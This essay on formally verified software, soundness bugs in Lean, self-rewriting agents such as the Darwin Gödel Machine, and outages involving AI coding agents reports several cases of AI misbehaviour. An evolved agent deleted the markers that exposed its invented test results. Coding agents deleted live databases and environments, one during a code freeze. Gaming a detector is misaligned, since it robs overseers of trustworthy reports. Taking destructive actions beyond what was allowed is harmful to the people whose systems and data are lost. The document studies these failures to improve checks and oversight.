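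A specification can also limit the number of steps, as in Lehre's proofs about search algorithms. But somebody has to think of including that limit, along with requirements for memory use, leaks of secret data through timing, and every other property that users take for granted.

### Faults at the edges of verified software

Older studies of verified software, all of it written by people, found faults in much the same places as Gopinathan did. Yang, Chen and colleagues built Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs, for *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011). They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and looked for differences. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs and found some in every compiler they tested.

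One of the 11 compilers was CompCert, most of which comes with a formal proof. Csmith found six bugs in its unverified front end, the part that first reads the C code. One test program checked whether −1 is less than or equal to a value that can only be 0 or 1. This is always true, but the version compiled by CompCert gave false. CompCert's main developer later extended the proof to cover the kind of conversion between number types involved in this comparison.

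Two more bugs came from the description of the processor that the proof relied on. One PowerPC processor instruction holds a 16-bit number, which can't be lower than −32,768. The description left out this limit, so CompCert could produce an instruction containing −44,432. The proof was valid for the processor as described, which differed slightly from the real one. In this case the assembler, the next program in the chain, rejected the instruction.

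Yang and colleagues tested CompCert for about six years of processor time and found no wrong translations in its verified middle part, which makes programs faster. All the other compilers they tested had bugs in that part. This is better evidence for proof than lean-zip is, because unverified compilers failed the same tests.

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, spent more than eight months looking for bugs in three verified systems that keep copies of data on several computers. They found 16:

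- Eleven were in or around the glue code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk.
- Three were in the verification tools, and two of these could make the tools accept incorrect programs.
- Two were in specifications.

They found none in the protocols that keep the copies consistent, which are notoriously hard to get right and which the proofs covered.

Nine of the eleven glue-code bugs made servers crash or hang, and some caused data loss. A system called Verdi regularly saved a snapshot of its data to disk, but its glue code erased the old snapshot before it had safely written the new one, so a crash in between destroyed the data. Another Verdi server crashed while helping a computer that had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind. The function responsible came from verified code, but it ran out of a type of memory that the proof didn't cover.

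Three research prototypes are a small sample. Still, the glue code and specifications came to only a few hundred lines in a typical system, so developers know where to test. Fonseca and colleagues wrote tests for these parts that detect 13 of the 16 bugs. IronFleet, the system with the least unverified code, had no bugs in its glue code.

A project may also contain less proof than its documentation suggests. Symbolic Software (2026) examined part of a verified cryptographic library that implements ML-KEM, an encryption method designed to resist quantum computers. It reports that the specification had contained an error since August 2024. The project listed the module as verified, but a build setting made the proof tool assume the module's proof instead of checking it. A real check would have compared the code with the faulty specification and probably exposed the difference. Symbolic Software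 is in a public dispute with the library's developers, so this is one side's account. But users of any verified program can ask for a list of the proofs that the tool skipped, which a script can produce.

### Faults in Lean's kernel

If a fault lets the kernel that checks proofs accept a contradiction, such as 0 = 1, the kernel can be made to accept any statement, because everything follows from a contradiction. Logicians call this kind of fault a soundness bug.

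On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, made with the help of AI. The conjecture states that any whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add one when it is odd. Lean accepted the disproof only because of a soundness bug. The kernel did not check one part of a complicated type of definition, and the disproof hid an invalid expression there. Lean's ordinary input system would have caught the expression, so the disproof used a program that passed the definition straight to the kernel.

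Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short contradiction and reported it on July 28. Lean's developers had a fix an hour later, according to their account, quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. They released the fix the same day in Lean 4.32.2 (2026).

Lean had other soundness bugs that summer. Version 4.32.1 of Lean (2026), released six days earlier, fixed one that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. The notes for Lean 4.33.0 (2026), released in August, list three more. Lean's developers recommend a tool called comparator for checking proofs from people or AI systems that might cheat. According to its documentation on ecosyste.ms, comparator confirms that a proof establishes the intended statement, uses only permitted assumptions and passes the kernel. Proofs that exploited two of the five soundness bugs, including the one behind the Collatz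 disproof, could pass comparator when it used only Lean's own kernel.

Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* notes that people have found soundness bugs in many proof assistants besides Lean, including Isabelle, which is older.

A bug in the proof checker is unlikely to let an honest mistake through, since the known exploits need very unusual definitions. But an AI system rewarded for accepted proofs during training might find such a bug, just as discovery loops find gaps in evaluators. The more developers use proof checkers to train and judge AI systems, the more these bugs will matter.

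### A fault in compiled code

In September 2026 the security company Trail of Bits published a "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem short enough to fit in a screenshot. Anthropic's real Lean proof has 13 million lines. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* explains that the trick exploited a mismatch between the mathematical definition and the compiled version of a function that cuts a piece out of a text, not a fault in the kernel. For a position far beyond the end of the text, the definition gives an empty piece, but the compiled version returned the whole text. The "proof" used both results to show that an empty text equals a non-empty one, and derived the theorem from that contradiction.

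The kernel normally works from the definition alone. But it can be slow at long calculations, so Lean lets a proof use the result of running compiled code. Such a proof also relies on the compiler, which Lean lists on request as an extra assumption. A mathematician who sees that assumption can reject the proof. A kernel bug is more dangerous for mathematics, because the list of assumptions may look normal.

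For software, the fault in compiled code may matter more than the other one. A mathematician can avoid compiled code, but people who use a verified program nearly always run the compiled version. If their program had used this function at such a position, the function would have returned the whole text, despite a valid proof that the piece is empty. Lean's developers fixed the memory error behind the fault about three hours after the report and removed the remaining difference within five days.

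Developers can replace the compiler in the trusted base, but they then have to trust the replacement. Amazon uses a verified Lean program to protect personal data in one of its services. According to the Lean slides, a special translator converts this program for use, so Amazon relies on that translator instead of Lean's compiler. A verified compiler such as CompCert further reduces what developers have to trust.

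### Several independent checkers

The usual remedy for kernel bugs is to check each proof with several separately written kernels, so that a false proof has to exploit a bug in every one. Yet the Collatz disproof also passed nanoda, a separate checker written in the programming language Rust, because nanoda had an unrelated bug at just the point where the disproof needed it. Nanoda's developer had fixed that bug a week before the report to Lean, so an up-to-date copy would have rejected the disproof. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report of nanoda's bug.

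Checkers also have to be independent. A third one, lean4lean, had the same bug as Lean's kernel because its programmers had based it on that kernel. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* warns that lean4lean "likely shares" some of the kernel's bugs. But lean4lean is written in Lean, so its developers can try to prove it correct, and *Lean4Lean* (2026) reports some progress.

A second check adds little time. Nanoda checked all of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, in 16 minutes, about half the time the official kernel took, according to Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "mathlib"*. The arena also gives each checker a set of invalid proofs and counts how many it wrongly accepts. Developers who train AI systems on proofs could keep one checker out of training and use it only on finished work. A model that had learned to exploit the other checkers would then have had no practice exploiting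 this one.

Checking a proof with more kernels doesn't help if the compiler or runtime is faulty. It also doesn't help if the theorem is the wrong one, because every sound kernel should accept a valid proof of it.

### Whether AI can write the specification

AI systems can already write specifications that look reasonable, but it is hard to know how often they are right. Breen and colleagues had a language model compare their 250 Dafny specifications with the original contest problems, and 14 (5.6%) needed changes to their meaning. That is a smaller share than Feng and colleagues found in two other benchmarks. Contest problems have short and precise descriptions, so error rates may well be higher for ordinary software, where much of what people want isn't written down.

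Mutation testing can also check a specification. Someone breaks the program on purpose and sees whether it still passes verification. Fonseca and colleagues did this with IronFleet, whose code ignored repeated copies of the same request because networks sometimes duplicate messages. The researchers changed seven lines to switch this protection off, and the program still passed. Without the protection, a request to add $100 to an account could add $200. IronFleet's developers replied that they knew the specification didn't cover this and that another part of the system could handle it. They added a comment to make that clear.

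Deliberately breaking a program to see whether verification fails reveals requirements missing from the specification, but not wrong ones. Suppose a shop gives refunds within 30 days of delivery, and an AI system writes a specification that counts from the date of the order. A program that meets this specification will wrongly refuse some customers. If someone changes the program to count from delivery, verification will fail, which makes the specification look strong.

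Examples are better at catching this. Someone who knows the refund rules can list a few cases with the right decisions, including an order that took two weeks to arrive, and a tool can check whether the specification gives the same results. Two AI systems could also write specifications separately, and a proof tool could look for a case where they differ. If one counts the days from the order and the other from delivery, a person only has to decide which is right. If both make the same mistake, the tool won't find a difference. To make shared mistakes less likely, developers could use models from different companies and give them different descriptions of the same rules.

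De Moura points out that a specification for a voting system or a medical device depends on values as well as logic, and that writing it formally at least lets people see and argue about the choices. An AI system can explain a specification in plain language, but the people who will live with the results should decide whether it is the right one.

### What a proof can establish about a heuristic

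A heuristic has no single right answer for a specification to require, but a proof can rule out very bad ones. In online bin packing, suppose the code around the heuristic opens a new bin only when an item fits in none of the open ones, and lets the heuristic choose among the bins with room. Let each bin hold 1 unit. When a new bin opens, its first item is too big for the space left in any earlier bin. Any two bins therefore hold more than 1 unit between them, so at most one bin can be half full or less. If there are *N* bins, the total size of the items is more than (*N* − 1)/2. Even the best possible packing needs at least as many bins as that total, so

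$$N_{\min}>\frac{N-1}{2}\quad\Rightarrow\quad N\le 2N_{\min}$$

No such heuristic, even one that chooses at random, can use more than twice as many bins as necessary for any sequence of items.

The guarantee is useful but very loose. A limit of 100% can't help anyone choose between FunSearch's rule and the standard one, since both stayed within 4% of the theoretical minimum on simulated items. Mathematicians can often prove tighter limits for particular rules, but worst-case limits may still be a poor guide to typical performance. A proof about average performance depends on an assumption about which items will arrive, and doesn't apply if that assumption is wrong.

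Similarly, a proof could show that Google's scheduling rule never divides by zero, provided that every job requests some memory and some processor time. Dafny would reject the formula until someone established this. But no proof could show how much computing capacity the rule will save next year. That depends on which jobs people run, so it can only be measured in use.

### A comparison at equal cost

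Studies so far show that verified parts of programs have very few faults, but not whether proofs make whole programs safer than other ways of spending the same money. To find out, researchers could choose 20 widely used libraries, such as ones that read images or archives, and have AI agents rewrite each one twice on the same budget, once with proofs and once with tests and fuzzing instead. A separate team would then attack both versions without knowing which was which, and count the faults that a user or attacker could trigger.

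The team would also record whether each fault was in verified code, unverified code, the trusted base or the specification. If the versions with proofs had a tenth as many serious faults as those without, the case for proof would be very strong, even if some faults remained in parsers and runtimes. If the two had about the same number, and most of the faults in the proved versions were in unverified parts, the agents should have spent less on proofs and more on testing those parts. The team would also have to check speed, since even a library with no faults is of little use if it is too slow.

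Specifications need a separate study, because attackers can't easily tell whether a program does what its owners wanted. Researchers could have AI systems write specifications for several hundred real business rules, let the owners correct them before use, and follow the resulting programs for a year. Each time someone changed a specification, the researchers would record whether the owner's needs had changed or the specification had been wrong from the start. If only one in a thousand specifications had been wrong, people could reasonably leave most of this work to AI systems, but if one in 20 had been, someone who knows the business would still have to check every line.

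## Whether a system can check and release its own work

AI systems can already write algorithms, tests, specifications and proofs, so one system could design an algorithm, check it and release it without human involvement. The main danger is that the checks might fail for the same reason as the algorithm. This danger is clearest in programs that rewrite themselves, because a rewrite may also change the part that does the checking.

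### Two designs for self-rewriting programs

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a program that changes its own code only after proving that the change will help. One part of the program works on its task, while another part, the proof searcher, tries out possible rewrites together with possible proofs. The searcher starts from axioms (statements it takes as given) about the hardware, the environment, the rewards for doing the task and the program's own code. At time *t*, the program's aim is to make its expected future reward as large as possible:

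$$u=E\Big[\sum_{\tau=t}^{T} r(\tau)\Big]$$

Here *r*(*τ*) is the reward at step *τ*, and *T* is the last step. The searcher has to prove that *u* will be higher if the program makes the rewrite now than if it leaves its code alone and keeps searching, which might turn up a better rewrite later. The rewrite may replace any part of the program, even the proof searcher.

Schmidhuber accepts that the program must ignore improvements it can't prove, including those whose proofs would take too long to find. That rules out most changes anyone would want to make to a coding agent. A tool for searching files would probably help such an agent, but the benefit depends on how a language model uses it, and nobody knows how to write axioms for that.

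For this reason, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with tests. Their system began with one simple coding agent and kept an archive of its descendants. In each round, an agent from the archive read the logs of its attempts at a benchmark, proposed a new feature and wrote it into its own code. The new version tried 10 coding tasks, and more if it did well. It joined the archive if it could still edit code. The language models inside the agents stayed the same, so all the progress came from the code around them.

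After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of a sample of SWE-bench Verified tasks, up from 20%. On Polyglot, a benchmark in several programming languages, the score rose from 14% to 38% on the 50 tasks in the search, but only from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. Nearly a third of the apparent gain therefore seems to have been luck or overfitting. The rest looks real. The improvements also helped a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with which the evolved agent solved 59.5% of the SWE-bench sample and the original agent solved 19%.

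Zhang and colleagues also used the system to correct a fault in the agents. Instead of running a test, the language model sometimes made up a command and results in which every test passed. To detect this, the researchers had the agent's code print special markers whenever it used a tool. If the markers turned up in the model's own text, the model had invented the result. One evolved agent scored 1.67 out of 2 by reducing the problem. Another scored the full 2 after only two changes because, against its instructions, it had deleted the code that printed the markers. The model could then invent results without being detected. The researchers had hidden the detector's code from the agents, and they report that such tricks were more common when they didn't hide it.

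The system could not change its benchmark or its rules for choosing parents. It also ran in isolation, and Zhang and colleagues did not use its agents on real projects, so the experiment tested self-improvement but not whether a system can release its own work. Two newer systems, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, can also rewrite their own improvement procedure, according to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026). *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by the performance of whole family lines of agents. If such a system could also edit its evaluator, it could raise its score in many ways besides deleting markers.

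### The obstacle from Löb's theorem

A self-rewriting system that relied on proofs would face a different problem. Suppose program A is to hand control to a more capable successor, B, which will act only after proving that the action is safe. A can't check B's future proofs in advance. *New report* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies AI safety, explains that if A could predict in detail what B would do, A would already be as smart as B. A therefore needs a general guarantee that whatever B proves is true.

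Suppose A and B both reason in the same formal system, *T*. If □*φ* means "*T* proves *φ*", then for every statement *φ* that B might prove about safety, A has to prove

$$\Box\varphi\rightarrow\varphi$$

Löb's theorem, from 1955, shows that *T* can prove this only for statements that it can already prove outright. The argument has four steps:

1. Suppose *T* proves that if *T* proves *φ*, then *φ* is true.
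2. Add to *T* the assumption that *φ* is false. The enlarged system can then conclude that *T* does not prove *φ*.
3. If *T* does not prove *φ*, then assuming that *φ* is false leads to no contradiction. The enlarged system has therefore proved that it contains no contradiction.
4. Gödel showed in 1931 that a system with basic arithmetic can prove this about itself only if it does contain a contradiction. So the assumption that *φ* is false contradicts *T*, which means that *T* proves *φ*.

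If *T* could give the guarantee for every statement, it could therefore prove every statement, including false ones. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) states that a proof system can guarantee its own proofs of a statement are correct only if it can already prove that statement. A could give the guarantee for B if A used a stronger proof system, but B's successor would then need a weaker system than B's, and each generation could prove less than the one before.

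The theorem doesn't stop a program such as Lean from checking proofs written by an AI system. Lean checks each finished proof individually, so it needs no guarantee about proofs it hasn't checked. The theorem matters when a system replaces its checker and nothing inspects the new checker's decisions. A developer can avoid this problem by using a small, unchanging program to check every proof, while letting the part that writes algorithms improve without limit. Even if a system could prove its own reliability, the proof would be weak evidence, because a system that contains a contradiction can prove anything.

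Researchers have proposed several ways around the obstacle. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) suggests letting the successor think but not act. For a machine that rewrites its own code, this could mean limiting which parts it may change. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become contradictory when agents can reason about themselves, and proposes two alternatives that do not.

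Another approach is for the agent to reason with probabilities instead of proofs. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) starts from Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem doesn't apply to probabilistic reasoning. It sketches proofs that, under certain conditions, an agent would have no reason to modify itself. One condition is that the agent's success depends on what it does and not on how its code works. One of the proofs also assumes that the agent's separate choices always fit together well, and the paper acknowledges that the agent's trust in itself then depends on a "bold and unjustifiable assumption". Even a complete proof would show only that the agent wants to keep its way of making decisions, including any mistakes in it.

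MIRI considers it unlikely that real agents would base their behaviour entirely on proofs. A company that automated its releases would more likely combine proofs with tests and reviews by several AI models, hoping one would catch what the others missed.

### Checkers that make the same mistakes

The share of faults that get past two checkers depends on how often both miss the same ones:

$$P(\text{both miss})=P(\text{A misses})\times P(\text{B misses, given that A missed})$$

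If checkers A and B each miss 10% of faults and their mistakes are unrelated, together they miss 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. But if B misses 60% of the faults that A missed, together they miss 0.1 × 0.6, or 6%.

More checkers of the same kind may then add very little. Suppose all such checkers miss the same 5.8% of faults, and each also misses 4.4% of the rest by chance. One checker would miss about 10% of faults and two about 6%, as in the example above. Three would still miss 5.8%, compared with 0.1% if their mistakes were unrelated.

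In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether programmers working separately make unrelated mistakes. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from the same specification for a simplified missile-defence system, and Knight and Leveson ran each program on a million random inputs. Six programs never failed, and the average failure rate was about 0.07%. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, roughly ten times as many as unrelated mistakes would have produced, and eight programs failed together on two of those inputs.

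A later analysis of the faults showed that some students had made the same logical error, while others had made different errors that caused failures on the same difficult inputs. Having authors work separately therefore doesn't prevent shared failures, because some parts of a problem are hard for everyone.

Language models may have even more in common than the students did, since developers train them on much of the same text. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models choosing at random among three wrong answers would agree only a third of the time. The larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI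 Oversight* (2025), Goel and colleagues found that models acting as judges give higher scores to models similar to themselves.

These experiments tested question answering, not code review, so this 60% isn't the share of faults that two AI reviewers would both miss. Researchers could measure that share by planting faults in code. Still, the results suggest that a system should combine different kinds of check. A program that compares the coefficients of a matrix scheme is unlikely to miss the same faults as a language model, because it doesn't have to interpret anything.

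### Tests and reports by the agent itself

Code and its test are most likely to share an error when one agent writes both. If the code doesn't handle an empty list, for example, the test will probably leave out that case too.

In *EXECCRITIC*, Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026) gave testing and repair to separate agents. The test agent wrote a test from the problem report without seeing the repair, and the repair agent could not change that test. Separating the jobs did not help by itself. The repair agent solved 61.2% of SWE-bench Verified tasks without such tests, but only 57.3% with tests from an agent built on the same model, because some of those tests checked for the wrong behaviour. With tests from a stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, it solved 65.3%.

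Tao and colleagues then trained the test agent. A good test should fail on the faulty code and pass on the developers' own fix, and training raised the share of the agent's tests that did both from 22.2% to 62.2%. The trained test and repair agents together solved 72.6% of tasks. The trained repair agent alone solved 68.3%, so the separate tests accounted for only 4.3 points of the improvement.

Existing tests aren't always enough either. *Done, But Still Working* (Yang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) examined 893 runs in which an agent had seen its tests pass. In about half of them, the agent had run the file to which the benchmark later adds its hidden tests, and 28% of the patches from these runs still failed the hidden tests. When the agent had run other project tests or only its own script, 40% failed.

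Further work by the same agent corrected few of these mistakes. With one set of tools, 25–34% of the runs with a passing test had a faulty patch at that point, but only 2–6% of the runs later corrected it. When Yang and colleagues asked the agent 439 times whether it was ready to submit, it answered yes only 6–7% of the time, although most of the patches it judged unready were already correct. A fresh copy of the model, acting as a judge, did no better than a rule that stopped the agent when the same patch had passed its tests twice. These figures come from one fairly small open model, Qwen3.6-27B, and stronger models probably have lower failure rates.

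Agents also report on their own work in words, but these reports can be badly wrong. In *Self-Reports Are Not Verification*, Pan, Zhou and Hu (2026) had three language models run evolutionary searches in a word-guessing game, which ranks every guess by how close its meaning is to a hidden word. Before seeing the result, each model estimated the chance that its guess would rank in the top 100. The researchers could then use the game's ranking to check every prediction exactly.

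| Model | Average stated chance | Actual success rate | Overstated by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 14B | 47.7% | 10.0% | 4.8 |
| Gemma-4 12B | 75.3% | 12.3% | 6.1 |
| Ministral-3 14B | 67.9% | 7.3% | 9.3 |

Of the three models, Gemma best distinguished its better guesses from its worse ones, but its stated probabilities were the least accurate. Such a model could help decide which of its algorithms to test first, but not whether one is safe to release. Selection didn't improve the stated probabilities because it rewarded good guesses rather than accurate predictions. Pan and colleagues also found no measurable effect when they replaced the explanations passed from one generation to the next with filler. All three models are small, and guessing words is very different from writing code, so the factors themselves may not carry over.

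### Weaker reviewers and stronger agents

A company could instead have a different model review the agent's work. The reviewer might be weaker than the agent, for example because the company trusts an older model more than a new one. In *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested six reviewers on 154 attempts by GPT-5.4 to repair software. Of these attempts, 101 were defective, most of them because something was missing.

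In one case, a program was supposed to reject any value other than true or false for a search setting. The agent added a check for values outside the list (True, False) and a test. But the programming language Python treats the number 1 as equal to True, so the repaired program still accepted 1. The change looked sensible, and a reviewer would have had to remember how Python treats 1 to notice the fault.

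In a first sample of 32 attempts, the smallest reviewer saw only the code changes and accepted all nine attempts that had omissions. GPT-4.1 caught 27% of the defective attempts. The researchers then gave the reviewers an organised summary that listed possible omissions, but nobody had checked whether these were real. With this summary, GPT-4.1 caught 91% of the defective attempts but also rejected 86% of the good ones.

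Results from the benchmark's official tests made a much larger difference. With them, two of the six reviewers judged all 122 remaining attempts correctly, though reviewers need little judgment when they have those results. Real projects don't have these hidden tests, so Guo and colleagues also tried AI-written tests, keeping only those that failed on the unrepaired code. These tests caught 76% of the defective attempts but wrongly rejected 66% of the good ones.

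The published rates imply that the procedure accepted about 19 attempts, about 15 of them defective. Most of GPT-5.4's attempts on these tasks were defective to begin with, so the share of defects among accepted attempts would be lower for an agent that usually succeeds. Guo and colleagues do not recommend accepting a patch just because an AI-written test passes. Larger reviewer models were not consistently better than smaller ones, and a reliable test mattered more than the reviewer's size.

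### Source code and the compiler that built it

Even a perfect reviewer of source code could miss a fault that enters during compilation. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, gave the classic argument in *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984). Suppose someone alters a compiler so that it adds a secret password whenever it translates the login program. Anyone who read the compiler's source code would notice. So the attacker adds a second alteration, which makes the compiler insert both alterations whenever it translates its own source code. After compiling this version once, the attacker deletes both alterations from the source. The source code is now clean, but the compiled compiler still adds them to every new version of itself.

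David A. Wheeler's reply, *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2005), uses a second, independent compiler:

1. The tester compiles the suspect compiler's source code with the independent compiler. The result should behave exactly as the source describes, although its machine code will look different.
2. The tester uses that result to compile the same source code again.
3. The tester also has the suspect compiler compile its own source code, and compares the outputs of steps 2 and 3 bit by bit.

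If the suspect compiler matches its source, the two outputs should be identical, because programs with the same behaviour produced both. A difference means the compiler contains something that isn't in its source, or some harmless detail, such as the date, has got into the output. The independent compiler can be slow and have faults of its own, as long as it doesn't contain the same alteration. The method can't detect a fault in the source code itself, so somebody still has to check the source.

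*Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (2026) extends Thompson's concern to self-modifying agents, whose later versions can inherit a weakness from the benchmarks that shaped earlier ones. Wheeler's comparison has no close equivalent for such agents, because two agents rarely write identical code for the same request. A tester would have to compare how their programs behave instead.

### When release without approval would be justified

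Whether a person should approve a release depends on how much harm the approval is likely to prevent. Suppose that a share *q* of the changes that pass every automatic check are faulty, and that a fault costs *L* on average. A reviewer who costs *R* per change would catch a share *c* of the faulty ones. The review is worth its cost if

$$c\,q\,L>R$$

If 1% of changes are faulty and a $200 review catches half of them, review saves money when the average fault costs more than $40,000. A change that could waste a few hundred dollars of computing time could be released without review, but one that might expose a hospital's records should not be. This calculation is less useful for harm that money can't repair, and it doesn't determine who is responsible.

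For algorithms that produce a single object, such as a method for multiplying 4 × 4 matrices, *q* is close to zero if a complete and exact check exists. A system could publish these without approval, as long as it can't alter the checking program. The same applies to short sorting routines that a test can cover completely. For longer programs with exact specifications, a person could approve the specification once and let the system release any version with a valid proof. The specification would have to limit running time and memory use, and the system would still have to test the parts the proof doesn't cover.

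Heuristics need a different arrangement, because their value depends on operating conditions. For a scheduling rule, people could set the limits in advance. Trusted code would offer the rule only suitable machines, the old rule would take over if the new one crashed, and a release would expand from 1% of machines only if it saved capacity. Within those limits, the system could try new rules every day without human approval. A heuristic that ranks patients for treatment is different, even if it has the same structure, because a bad ranking can do serious harm before any measurement reveals it.

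Ordinary software is the hardest case, since no automatic check covers requirements that nobody wrote down. A company could start by having people audit every release. After 300 releases in a row without a serious fault, the 3/*n* limit would put the true rate of such faults below 1%. That might be low enough to stop reviewing minor features that are easy to undo, but not changes to payments or access control.

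This audit record applies only to the version of the system that produced the audited releases. The Darwin Gödel Machine produced 80 new agents in about two weeks, and auditing 300 releases from each would mean 24,000 audits. A system that rewrites itself that often could never build a long enough record to justify letting it release its work without approval. Its developers could let it improve in isolation and put a new version into use only occasionally, after a fresh series of audits.

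People should still approve changes to the checker, the specification and the limits on what the system can access, because a mistake in any of these could affect every later release. Such changes are rare enough for someone to examine carefully. A new checker could first run alongside the old one on past releases and on programs with planted faults, and a person could investigate every case where their results differed.

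## What has happened when generated code was put into use

How much checking a system's releases need depends on how often they fail, which only experience in use can show. The public evidence consists of incident reports, industry surveys, and studies that compare AI-written changes with human-written ones. Nearly all of it concerns ordinary software that people produced with coding agents or assistants, and hardly any concerns algorithms from discovery loops, such as Google's scheduling rule.

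### The outages at Amazon

Amazon's shopping site and app stopped working for nearly six hours in March 2026, and the company blamed a faulty software deployment. According to the Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, a briefing note for a meeting of engineers described a "trend of incidents" in recent months and linked it to "Gen-AI assisted changes", among other factors. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the Financial Times saw two versions of the note and said the reference to AI was deleted before the meeting.

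Amazon replied that only one of the outages discussed at the meeting involved an AI tool, and that none involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer followed bad advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because a change can be AI-assisted even if a person typed every line of it. Amazon's reply also covers about a week of outages, while the note covers several months. AI-written code could have contributed to the earlier incidents, but neither account shows that it did. A leaked note and a company's denial are both much weaker evidence than a full incident report that identifies the faulty code.

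An earlier dispute concerns AWS, Amazon's cloud business. The Financial Times reported that a tool for tracking cloud costs failed for 13 hours in December 2025, after engineers let Amazon's coding agent Kiro make changes and it chose to delete and recreate the environment it was working in. Amazon calls this user error, saying someone had set up a role with the wrong access rights. It says the failure affected one service in one of its 39 regions and that no customer asked about it. Both explanations could be true if the agent chose the deletion and the role allowed it. Amazon has since required a second person to review access to live systems.

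### Agents that deleted databases

In July 2025 Replit's coding agent deleted a company's live database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change anything. Hall (2026) reports in *AI code quality* that Replit acknowledged the deletion and said it had not separated test data from live data well enough. Replit restored the data and now separates the two by default. In April 2026 another coding agent deleted a startup's live database and all its volume backups in nine seconds, according to Woodruff (2026) in *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It*.

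In these cases the agent did the harm directly, not through a program it had written. Tighter limits on its access would have helped, but testing its code or proving it correct would not. The deletions are therefore a strong argument against giving an agent control of live systems, but they are almost no evidence about whether the code it writes is correct.

### Outages with no known AI cause

Large services also fail for reasons other than AI-written code. In October 2025 a fault at AWS spread to many other services after two automatic processes interfered with each other and erased the network address of a central database service. Hall notes that AWS blamed a defect in its automation, not AI-written code.

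On November 13, 2026, Microsoft's email service went down for almost 24 hours. Woodruff, summarizing the company's first report, traces the outage to a bug in a fix that Microsoft had installed in July on the servers that direct traffic to its office software. The bug made servers lock up under one particular kind of load, which did not occur for more than three months. Then Microsoft moved traffic from Teams, its meeting software, onto servers shared with email, when almost 14% of their capacity was already out of service. As servers locked up, the system sent their users to the remaining ones and overloaded those too. Within two hours, over 80% of the servers had stopped responding. A staged release had not revealed the bug, and a rollback was no use because the change was months old.

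Microsoft said that AI agents had nothing to do with the outage. On the same day, a flood of connection attempts made an old telecom network unstable, and the US aviation regulator stopped all departures nationwide for over four hours.

Woodruff also cites a tracker that lists 63 major outages at AWS, Microsoft, Google and Cloudflare since 2020. There were about seven a year through 2025, then 19 in less than 11 months of 2026. The increase coincides with the spread of coding agents, but cloud services have also grown, and the tracker may record recent outages more thoroughly. The count doesn't show whether people or AI wrote the faulty code.

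### What the surveys asked

Companies that sell tools for finding faults have paid for several surveys about AI-written code. New Relic, which sells software for monitoring programs in use, hired a research firm to survey 200 American technology managers who have a say in which software to buy and whose organisations use generative AI to write software. In New Relic's *The 2026 State of AI Coding report* (2026), 78% of them said that production incidents (failures in live software) had increased over the past year, and 82% reported at least one production problem from AI-generated code in the past six months.

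New Relic advertises the report with the words "78% more incidents", which is a different claim. If 78% of companies had one more incident than the year before, the total might hardly have changed. Incidents can also increase while code gets better. A company that goes from 1,000 changes a month to 2,000 and cuts its fault rate from 1% to 0.8% will have 16 faults a month instead of 10.

New Relic also states that AI-generated code has about 1.7 times as many critical runtime issues as human code, but it cites this figure from a report by CodeRabbit, which sells automatic code review, not from its own survey. According to Woodruff, CodeRabbit examined 470 pull requests (proposed changes to a project) and found an average of 10.83 issues in the AI-generated ones and 6.45 in the human ones, a ratio of 1.7. The count appears to cover problems noticed in proposed code, not failures in use. Help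 Net Security's *Senior engineers are spending their week cleaning up AI-generated code* then presented the figure as New Relic's own finding.

*AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, October 2026) described a similar survey by Undo, a debugging company, of 300 senior engineering leaders at large American and British companies. Some 81% reported an incident or outage linked to AI coding tools in the previous six months. Qodo, which also sells code-checking tools, surveyed 500 people for *The AI Coding Paradox* and put the share of organisations with an AI-related incident at 89%.

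High percentages are almost inevitable when a survey question is whether something has happened at least once. If a company releases 1,000 AI-assisted changes in six months, and each has a one in 500 chance of causing an incident, the chance of at least one incident is about 86%. The same would be true of 1,000 handwritten changes with the same incident rate. The surveys give no equivalent figures for human code, so they can't show that AI caused more failures than people would have. They do show that most managers have met at least one problem with AI-written code.

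### Faults in AI-written and human-written changes

Studies that follow individual changes give much better evidence. The largest is *Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production* (Tran, Lewis and colleagues, 2026). Tran, Lewis and their colleagues all work at Google, but they don't name the company they studied. The company's editing tools recorded which characters came from AI as programmers worked, so nobody had to guess later which code was generated. The study covers 3.52 million changes over a year, during which the AI share of new code rose from 29% to 69%. It compares the quality of the changes written in C++.

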